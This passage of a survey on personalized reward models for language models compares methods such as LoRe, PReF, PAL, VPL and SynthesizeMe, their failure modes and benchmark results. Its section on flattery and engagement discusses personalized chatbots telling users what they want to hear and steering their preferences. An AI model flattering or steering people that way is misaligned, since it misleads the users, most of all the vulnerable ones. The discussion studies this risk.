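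With this method, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The researchers say 10 to 20 are usually needed. More features allow finer distinctions between people but take more answers to fit. On an expanded version of PRISM with 40 answers per person, using more than six features helped little.

PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of responses, but PRISM's participants each had their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play the part of users, which gave them 50 judgments per prompt. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on PRISM without simulated users. LoRe doesn't need shared pairs because the existing reward model already gives similar responses similar numbers.

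Basis rewards are useful only if they differ from one another. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that combine several scoring components, called experts, with weights that depend on the prompt. Under ordinary training, the experts gave largely similar scores. The researchers then added penalties that made the experts differ more and made the model rely on fewer of them at a time. After they readjusted the weights on 50 examples of a new preference, this version improved by 25.8 points and the ordinary one by 9.6. The penalties also lowered overall accuracy in another test from 72.9% to 70.2%.

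### Ideal points

If the weight on detail is positive, more detail always raises the score. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses another model, taken from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closest to it. Suppose someone's ideal level of detail is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A response at 5 has a squared distance of 1 and a response at 9 has a squared distance of 9, so the person prefers the response at 5.

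The two models are closer than they look. If *a* is the ideal point and *f* is the response's position, then

−(*f* − *a*)² = 2*af* − *f*² − *a*²

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in a comparison. This leaves a personal weight times a feature, minus a penalty *f*² that is the same for everyone. A factorized reward could produce the same preferences by including *f*² as a feature.

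PAL learns a few prototype points from all users and sets each person's ideal point to a weighted average of them. With prototypes at 2 and 10, equal weights give an ideal point of 6. A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can want a detailed answer to a medical question and a short one about the weather. Bose and colleagues note that this version is a special case of the factorized reward.

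For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. In tests with simulated users, fitting the weights took more comparisons when there were more prototypes. With two prototypes, extra comparisons soon stopped helping.

### Reading a person's answers in one step

LoRe, PReF and PAL run a small fitting procedure for every new user. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), a method from Poddar and colleagues, replaces that procedure with a single step by a trained network called an encoder. The encoder takes a few comparisons that a person has answered and produces a latent variable, which is a user vector with a margin of uncertainty around each number. A second network takes this vector and a response and outputs a score. It doesn't have to use a dot product, so it can represent more complicated tastes. Both networks are trained on everyone's data, and neither needs further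 training for a new user. In the tests with language models, Poddar and colleagues likened the setup to asking each new user two to eight survey questions.

VPL's scores were on very different scales for different people. When a developer uses the scores to train one system for many people, those with the largest scores can dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the person would prefer that option to others in the data.

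*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which combines an encoder with basis rewards to measure the uncertainty in its estimate of each person's preferences. The encoder turns each answered comparison into an estimate with a variance, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with a smaller variance. If one answer gives an estimate of 1.0 with variance 0.5, and another gives 0 with variance 1.0, the weights are 2 and 1. The combined estimate is 0.67, with a variance of 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.33.

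Each basis reward has its own position and spread in the same space, and the model gives more weight to those near the person. During training, the model also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the basis rewards disagree. Suppose a person has equal weights on two basis rewards, and one favors response A by 2 points while the other favors response B by 1 point. The average favors A by 0.5 points, which would normally mean a 62% chance that the person prefers A. VRF's correction lowers this to 59%.

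When VRF combines answers, the combined variance doesn't depend on whether the answers agree, which is a weakness. Two answers that suggest 1.0 and −1.0 reduce the variance as much as two answers that both suggest 1.0. The correction for disagreeing basis rewards may partly compensate for this.

### Finding similar people on a graph

*CoPL* (2025) describes a reward model that works much like a nearest-neighbor method, using a graph that links people to the responses they have judged. A new user answers 8 or 16 questions, depending on the dataset, and the system estimates that user's tastes from those of earlier users who judged the same responses. A service would therefore have to ask new users some of the questions that earlier users answered. The tests used simulated users in two or four groups with shared tastes, so matches were easier to find than they would be among real people.

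Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, take user vectors directly from a recommender. They train LightGCN on records of which users interacted with which items, then score an AI agent's possible actions by comparing the text of each action with the user's vector, so past behavior can replace some of the comparisons. They also try to separate a person's own interests from a tendency to follow the crowd by emphasizing unpopular items in one part of the model and popular items in another. But in the published formula, the popularity weights are only added constants, so they can't change what either part learns.

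### Where should a new user start?

Before a new user has answered anything, PReF's penalty keeps the user vector at zero. Every response then gets the same score because PReF, unlike matrix factorization, has no item averages to use. PAL can start a new user at the average of its existing users.

CODuel, a method from *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), learns from earlier users' sessions which kinds of taste are common. It uses that mixture as its first estimate of a new user's taste and updates the estimate after every choice. The researchers tested it on tutoring, with language models playing the students. CODuel represents each student as a vector of seven numbers, one for each of six teaching styles and one for how closely the student's choices follow an automatic rating of which style suits the question. On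 new students and topics, it eliminated 44–48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of styles.

| Method | Shared by everyone | Specific to one person | Answers from a new user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | basis rewards | weights that add up to 1 | about 4, 9 or 50, by dataset | Bose and colleagues |
| PReF | response features | vector with positive or negative weights | 10–20 chosen questions | Shenfeld and colleagues |
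| PAL | prototypes and a map of responses | weights on the prototypes | more when there are more prototypes | Chen and colleagues |
| VPL | encoder and scoring network | latent variable | 2–8 | Poddar and colleagues |
| VRF | encoder and basis rewards | distribution, which sets the weights | no fixed number | Lee and colleagues |
| CoPL | graph and reward model | position among similar users | 8 or 16 | *CoPL* |
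| CODuel | mixture of common tastes | vector, updated after each choice | none to start, 24 per session | Puech and colleagues |

Most of these figures are the number of answers the researchers supplied, not the minimum required. A few answers also give very little information. A fixed set of four questions with two options each has only 16 possible answer patterns, so it can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people, however long the user vector is.

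### When the model ignores the person

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL failed to personalize its scores on data with varied prompts. Its encoder gave people with different tastes nearly the same latent variable, and the scoring network learned to ignore it, a failure statisticians call posterior collapse. As a result, VPL became a standard reward model that didn't account for personal taste.

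VPL's training objective helps to explain this, because it rewards accurate predictions but penalizes moving a person's latent variable away from a standard starting distribution. Moving the mean of one dimension from 0 to 1, with its variance unchanged, adds a penalty of 0.5 times a weight that the developer sets. The move improves the objective only if the gain in prediction is larger than that penalty. The scoring network already receives the full prompt and response, so it can often predict well without information about who is judging. If the encoder's early signals are also noisy, training does little to make the network use them.

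Accuracy alone may not reveal the problem, because a collapsed model can still predict the majority's choices. Kim and Kim use a swap test, which reverses every choice in one person's answers to create an imaginary person with the opposite taste, then runs both sets of answers through the encoder. If the results are the same, the encoder has ignored the choices. On a simple dataset about pets, VPL failed this test when built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but passed when built on a 3-billion-parameter model. In the version that passed, reversing the choices flipped the signs of the latent variable's average values and left the uncertainty about the same.

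Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds this mirror pattern into the training objective. A penalty on the average values is zero when the two people's values point in exactly opposite directions and highest when they point the same way. SPL also gives the latent variable more influence on the score when the variable clearly indicates the person's taste. Kim and Kim report that these changes reduced collapse and improved predictions.

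The mirror pattern is a sensible target because PReF's final step produces it automatically. If someone reverses every answer, logistic regression returns the same vector with all its signs flipped. But LoRe's weights are never negative, so it has to learn basis rewards for both sides of a taste.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports that VPL also collapsed in long simulated control tasks. The paper's method works without records of who made each choice. It subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's in every comparison, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers determine how much weight each direction gets.

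### Do the users differ enough?

A model can learn shared features only from differences that show up in the training users' choices. Suppose responses have two features, and every training user's vector is a multiple of (1, 1). Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two features. If the model overestimates a response's first feature by 0.3 and underestimates the second by 0.3, it still predicts all their choices correctly. But for a new user whose vector is (1, −1), the response's score is wrong by 0.6. More data from the original users can't correct this error, but data from a user whose vector is (1, 0) could.

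*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalizes this idea. The user vectors must together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change some user's best response. Covering all directions is sufficient but not necessary, because errors that never change anyone's best response don't matter.

Kang measures performance by regret, or how much less a user values the model's top choice than the best available response. The first theorem is that if the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the model runs, for a learner that always acts on its current estimate and never experiments just to gain information. The second is that if the condition fails, total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. Kang therefore describes user diversity as both sufficient and necessary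 for keeping total regret bounded.

The claim that the diversity condition is necessary looks doubtful. Both theorems assume that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, and that every user's best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The condition then seems to hold automatically. It could fail only if some wrong models came arbitrarily close to the true scores for every user and still recommended different responses, which the fixed margin rules out. Kang's separate theorem about learning from a fixed dataset doesn't list the condition among its assumptions.

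The theorems also apply only to a fixed group of users, but a service always has new users. The example with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) is therefore a better argument for training on varied people.

Existing datasets may not contain enough disagreement to fit a reward model to each person. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, different people judged the same pair 12,487 times in the training set and disagreed in only 701 cases, or about 6%. In the test set they never disagreed. Chen and colleagues, who developed PAL, suggest that disagreement is rare partly because strict instructions tell judges what to value instead of asking what they like. The researchers who collected a widely used dataset of summaries kept only judges who agreed with them often enough. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on those summaries, so the judges in that test probably differed from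 one another less than ordinary users would.

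## How well do personalized reward models work for real people?

On the few datasets of real people's choices, personalized reward models have been about as accurate as a non-personalized model trained on the same data. Many of the more encouraging results come from simulated users or from judgments that someone else made on a person's behalf.

### Simulated users

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a personalized reward model on three widely used collections of simulated users. In two, the users differ in which qualities of a response they care about. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user's score for a response combines the scores from several existing reward models in a way specific to that user.

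PersonalLLM simulates users whose preferences are personal combinations of shared scores, and the factorized reward assumes the same structure. Doing well on PersonalLLM therefore shows that a method can find this structure when it exists, but not that real tastes have it. Real people also misread responses and change their minds, which a simulation may leave out.

### Real people's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison on real people. It uses choices by 723 participants in PRISM and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between responses from two unnamed models. A typical PRISM participant contributed 22 pairs of responses, and a typical Arena user only seven.

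SynthesizeMe describes each person in words instead of numbers:

1. A language model guesses why the person chose each response, and the program keeps the explanations that best predict the person's other choices.
2. The model turns these explanations into a short written persona.
3. The program picks the past choices that are most helpful as examples.

The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a judge, which is either an untrained language model or a reward model fine-tuned on many people's choices. This table shows how often each method picked the response the person had chosen. All of them use Llama 3.1 8B:

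| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Untrained judge with persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Non-personalized reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Same reward model with persona | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Same reward model with persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The non-personalized reward model easily beat PAL and VPL, which learn a vector for each user, but it had also trained on more data, so the fair comparison is in the last three rows. Across three sizes of Llama, adding personal information changed the reward model's accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points on Arena and between −1.6 and +0.5 points on PRISM. All the changes are within the margins of error, about 5 points for Arena and 1.7 for PRISM.

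Ryan and colleagues tested seven untrained judges from Alibaba's Qwen family, OpenAI and Google on PRISM, and personas improved all of them, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. But a person's past choices also give hints about what PRISM participants in general like, just as a player's history may have given GPT-5 hints about players in general in *Rushes*. A reward model trained on PRISM already has that information. Since personas added almost nothing to the trained model, much of the benefit to untrained judges may have come from this general information. Giving the judges another person's persona would test this directly.

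Ryan and colleagues also filtered their test pairs. They kept only questions that a language model rated as suitable for personalization, and only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. This makes untrained judges score lower than they would on ordinary pairs. However, *PEBS* (2026) reports a similar result without that filter. A non-personalized reward model scored 64.0% on choices by 278 PRISM participants who were not in its training data.

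Training on one person's choices alone seems to work worse. *EXACT* (2026) fitted a separate reward model to each of a small sample of PRISM participants, with about 20 pairs per person. Accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 58.9%, depending on the language model. The tests used different pairs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern resembles the one in recommender systems, where other people's choices are more useful for prediction than a person's own when each person has made only a few.

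### Judgments made on people's behalf

Some benchmarks start with real people but don't ask them to choose between answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the answer that followed the list higher.

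Gemini 3 Flash also had the best score in any of the three subject areas, 75.9%. It had no information about the person, so the score measures how often personal wishes coincide with what makes a good answer for anyone. The two answers also differed slightly in general quality. Human checkers rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the second kind 4.3 to 4.6.

When Gemini received the person's list, it got 98–99% of pairs right. Working out what someone wants from their earlier questions is the difficult part. The clearest test uses GPO, a method that predicts preferences from a few examples. Adding a profile of the person changed its accuracy by between −0.8 and +4.7 points, with an average gain of 1.5. Two of the other methods still received some information about the person in their "without profile" versions, so their results are harder to interpret.

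Ma and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that a high score on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They compared only six reward models. The correlation between the benchmark and practical rankings was 0.26 when the models were used to pick the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they were used to train a chatbot. The least accurate model on the benchmark came second in both practical tests.

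*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for correctness and length. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely above chance. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge averaged about 65%, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English.

These scores are weak evidence about individual taste. The judges were experts who had trained for eight hours with a common scoring guide, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three judges agreed on it. A low score therefore means that a reward model failed to match the judges' shared standard of good writing. The 52.7% figure may also be slightly wrong, because two of the four standard models have identical published English scores in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying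 error.

Other people's ratings of personalized responses are also unreliable. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several reward models to predict these ratings and got correlations of only about 0.3, roughly what Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 achieved as judges. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, which explains part of the low correlations. The paper argues that users should ideally judge the responses themselves.

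### How much is there to gain?

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates what a chatbot service could gain by fitting responses to each user. The researchers used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features, and how much these tastes vary from person to person. They then simulated users with these tastes and predicted which responses they would prefer. Nobody voted on those responses, so the study did not measure whether real people would choose them.

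Each method in the table competes against always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user:

| How the service chooses | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Among ten models' responses, by prompt alone | 54% |
| Among ten models' responses, by prompt and known tastes | 65% |
| Among ten models' responses, by prompt and tastes learned from 40 votes | 60% |
| Among ten Gemini responses, by prompt and known tastes | 61% |
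| One model per user, chosen in advance from 40 votes | 53% |
| Gemini alone, with the user's tastes stated in the prompt | 68% |

Knowing the user raises the win rate from 54% to 65%, but the service has to generate ten responses and serve one. Most of the benefit remains when all ten responses come from Gemini, with a win rate of 61%. When the service has to choose a model before seeing any responses, the win rate falls to 53%.

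Stating preferences in the prompt is much simpler and does about as well. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as a preference for tables or concise answers. Links account for 42% of the gain from these instructions, and the preference model gives credit for links even if they don't work. If links are worth nothing, stating preferences wins 61% of the time and choosing among ten models wins 64%.

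All of these figures depend on the assumption that each person's tastes are stable. The researchers treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they couldn't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants. Suppose someone prefers a table when comparing phones and plain prose when asking for advice. If the model's summary of the prompt misses that difference, the model counts the two votes as evidence that tastes vary between people. A service that learned this person's taste from the first vote would mispredict the second. The gain from knowing the user could therefore be well below the estimate.

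### Do people rank chatbots differently?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models for each of 115 active Arena users, then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from all users combined. The average correlation was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that updates a model's rating after every vote. They conclude that overall rankings are a poor guide for most individuals.

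Much of the disagreement could be noise. The users averaged 59 questions each, and every vote involves two models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Suppose that all 115 people had exactly the same tastes, and that the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 0.7. A model one standard deviation above average would then beat an average model 67% of the time. A vote between evenly matched models carries 0.25 units of information, so six votes carry 1.5 units and leave a standard error of 1 / √1.5 = 0.82. The expected correlation between a person's ranking and the true one is then roughly

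0.7 / √(0.7² + 0.82²) = 0.65

For someone with 25 votes, the minimum in the study, it falls to about 0.48. Ties and uncertainty about the opposing models would lower both figures further. An average of 0.43 is therefore not far below what identical tastes could produce.

The figure of 0.04 is harder to explain. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the calculation rather than people's tastes. Bradley–Terry estimates can become extreme when a model has only a few votes and won or lost them all, but frequent winners should still rank near the top. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the average correlations differ from zero, which doesn't separate taste from noise. Splitting each person's votes in half would be more informative. If tastes differ, each half should match the other better than it matches a stranger's votes.

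The researchers also predicted each person's ratings of the models from the topics and style of that person's questions. For Elo ratings, the error was 35% lower than when predicting the average ratings for everyone. But the test had only 18 people, and the researchers had chosen their neural network by its score on those same people, so the improvement is probably exaggerated.

### Use stronger baselines

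Recommender research suggests comparing every personalized reward model with two simpler models trained on the same choices. These are a non-personalized reward model, which corresponds to the popularity baseline, and a factorized reward model, which corresponds to matrix factorization. Both need careful tuning. In the SynthesizeMe tests, personal information made a clear difference only to judges that had not been trained on other people's choices.

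A new service may not have thousands of choices with which to train a baseline. Its realistic alternative is an untrained judge, so gains over that judge matter even if they come from learning what users in general like. This is a good reason to report comparisons with both the untrained judge and a trained baseline, but not to describe the whole gain as personalization.

### Score the personal part separately

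A model can score 64% on PRISM without any information about who is judging, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of personalization. Researchers can instead test on pairs that people disagreed about, or replace each person's history with a stranger's. If accuracy is 66% with the right history and 65% with a stranger's, personal information accounts for one percentage point.

*PEARL* (2026) reports that PRISM participants' average ratings have a standard deviation of 11.5 points on a scale from 1 to 100, and interprets this as substantial disagreement. But much of this variation may only reflect user offsets, which cancel out when one person compares two responses.

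Focusing on individual tastes could distract developers from what matters more to users. In the Arena votes, accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices. All else equal, an average user would prefer a response scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy to one scored 3 about 73% of the time. If standard reward models also miss widely shared standards of good writing, fixing that might help more people than fitting individual tastes. Separate scores for shared standards and individual tastes would let developers see which they are improving.

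### Collect more choices and shared comparisons

Existing datasets tend to have many people or many choices per person, but not both. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses data from 1,287 PRISM participants, who had an average of six conversations each, and from 40 people who each compared about 3,750 pairs of Reddit summaries. In the SynthesizeMe tests on Arena, an untrained judge's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice it received, up to the maximum of 15. In the simulation based on Arena votes, 10 choices closed 29% of the gap between knowing nothing about a user's tastes and knowing them fully, and 40 choices closed 58%.

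Having many people judge the same pairs would show where they disagree and which tastes go together. Collaborative filtering depends on knowing which tastes go together. Repeating some pairs weeks later would show how stable each person's answers are.

The main difficulty is the cost of collecting judgments. Researchers who can afford 20,000 judgments can collect 20 from each of 1,000 people or 200 from each of 100. The smaller group shows each person's preferences more clearly but may leave out unusual tastes. When everyone judges the same pairs of answers, people also have to judge answers to questions they didn't ask, which they may care less about.

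In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) doubt that a record of each person's choices is the right starting point. They argue that preferences change too much with context to treat people as having fixed tastes. Their method learns a small set of reward functions without recording who made each choice. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They prove that a few functions can nearly achieve this, and that the number needed depends on how much error is acceptable, not on how many people there are.

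The method can represent disagreement, but it can't identify which tastes belong to the same person. Suppose half of all people like detailed answers and half like informal ones. Those percentages would be the same whether the same people like both or nobody does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Predicting one person's next choice still requires knowing which choices came from the same person.

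### Ask people for reasons

Reviews helped language models predict ratings because they explained what people liked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a similar idea with 30 participants. In one study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character behaved respectfully while collecting apples near others' orchards. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas.

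Participants explained their judgments of a few examples to a system based on GPT-3.5. The system suggested what they might be basing their decisions on, offered alternatives, and asked them to respond. GPT-3.5 then used the whole conversation to predict their other judgments. The comparison included a version without this dialogue, and small neural networks trained on 30 labeled scenarios per person:

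| Method | Respectful behavior | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved accuracy over explanations alone by 9 and 12 points in the two studies, though the second result comes from only nine people. Other people's judgments were more useful when participants agreed more. The network trained on everyone's labels did almost as well as the networks trained on individuals for driving, but no better than chance for respect, where participants disagreed more.

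However, the dialogue took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed participants worked, labeling 30 scenarios would have taken about eight minutes in the first and seven in the second. In the driving study, labels therefore gave much better predictions in less than half the time. A newer language model might make better use of the conversation, but this result is a serious objection to asking people for reasons instead of choices.

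General reasons can also be too vague to help, as with the PRISM participants' importance ratings. It seems best to mainly collect choices and ask for a reason when a choice is surprising or the model is uncertain.

### Flattery and engagement

A model that learns one person's preferences may tell that person what they want to hear. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could make this kind of flattery worse and encourage people to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. They also cite earlier research that raised concerns about recommenders influencing people's opinions and amplifying extreme views. They don't measure any of these effects in their own system.

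Personalization could also reduce flattery for some people. Suppose half of users give agreement a weight of +2 and half give it a weight of −1. A single reward model would use a weight of about +0.5 and make the chatbot slightly too agreeable with everyone. Personal weights would remove the flattery for people who dislike it and increase it for people who want it most. Average flattery could stay the same while the most vulnerable people received more, so it should be measured for individual users as well as on average.

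A system that asks about preferences can also change them. In Blair and colleagues' first study, several participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested alternatives. Some found this useful, and the researchers see such reflection as a benefit. But such conversations could also steer people toward preferences that are easy or profitable to satisfy.

Commercial incentives add to the concern. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* notes that if most people use free, ad-supported services, companies will weigh the cost of better responses against engagement and advertising revenue. A personalized reward model trained on time spent chatting could favor responses that users don't prefer, as Twitter's engagement feed did with political posts in Milli and colleagues' study. Training it on users' deliberate judgments would help, although people can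 also deliberately choose flattery.

### Privacy

The same record that improves predictions also reveals more about a person. Anyone with access to a written persona can read it, and some of the personas that Ryan and colleagues generated for Arena users mentioned social and environmental concerns. A user vector is harder to read, but a company could still use it to infer that user's sensitive traits if it knew those traits for other users with similar vectors.

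Readable personas also have the advantage that people can inspect and correct them, which may be necessary. Ryan and colleagues had a language model compare personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. It rated personas from the largest Llama model a strong match for the right person 56% of the time and for a random person 46–47% of the time.

Some designs need less personal data. In a factorized reward, the shared features don't depend on any one user once training ends, so a service could store each person's few weights on their own device. Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't need to link choices to people, but it loses most of the ability to predict an individual's choices.

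### Which standards should stay the same?

Accuracy is the clearest case for a common standard. The Arena estimates suggest that 16% of users give no weight to it, and a reward model fitted to those users would give true answers no advantage over false ones. These users may still want accurate answers, since someone who votes for a confident wrong answer may not know that it is wrong. The language model that scored accuracy also made mistakes, which could make some users look indifferent to it.

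A developer can give accuracy and safety the same weight for everyone and personalize only features such as length, format and tone. Ryan and colleagues recommend a separate system that checks responses against strictly enforced ethical guidelines. Halpern and colleagues prefer to limit personalization by using only a few reward functions and removing those that disagree most with the population. Their rule measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful, so it could also remove a harmless minority taste.

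Deciding when to personalize and when to apply a common standard is harder for questions about values. PRISM focuses on values and controversial subjects, where people can reasonably want different answers. A common standard on those subjects would impose the views of the majority or the developer, which is the problem personalization is meant to solve. The case for a common standard is much stronger when an answer is factually wrong or could harm someone other than the user.
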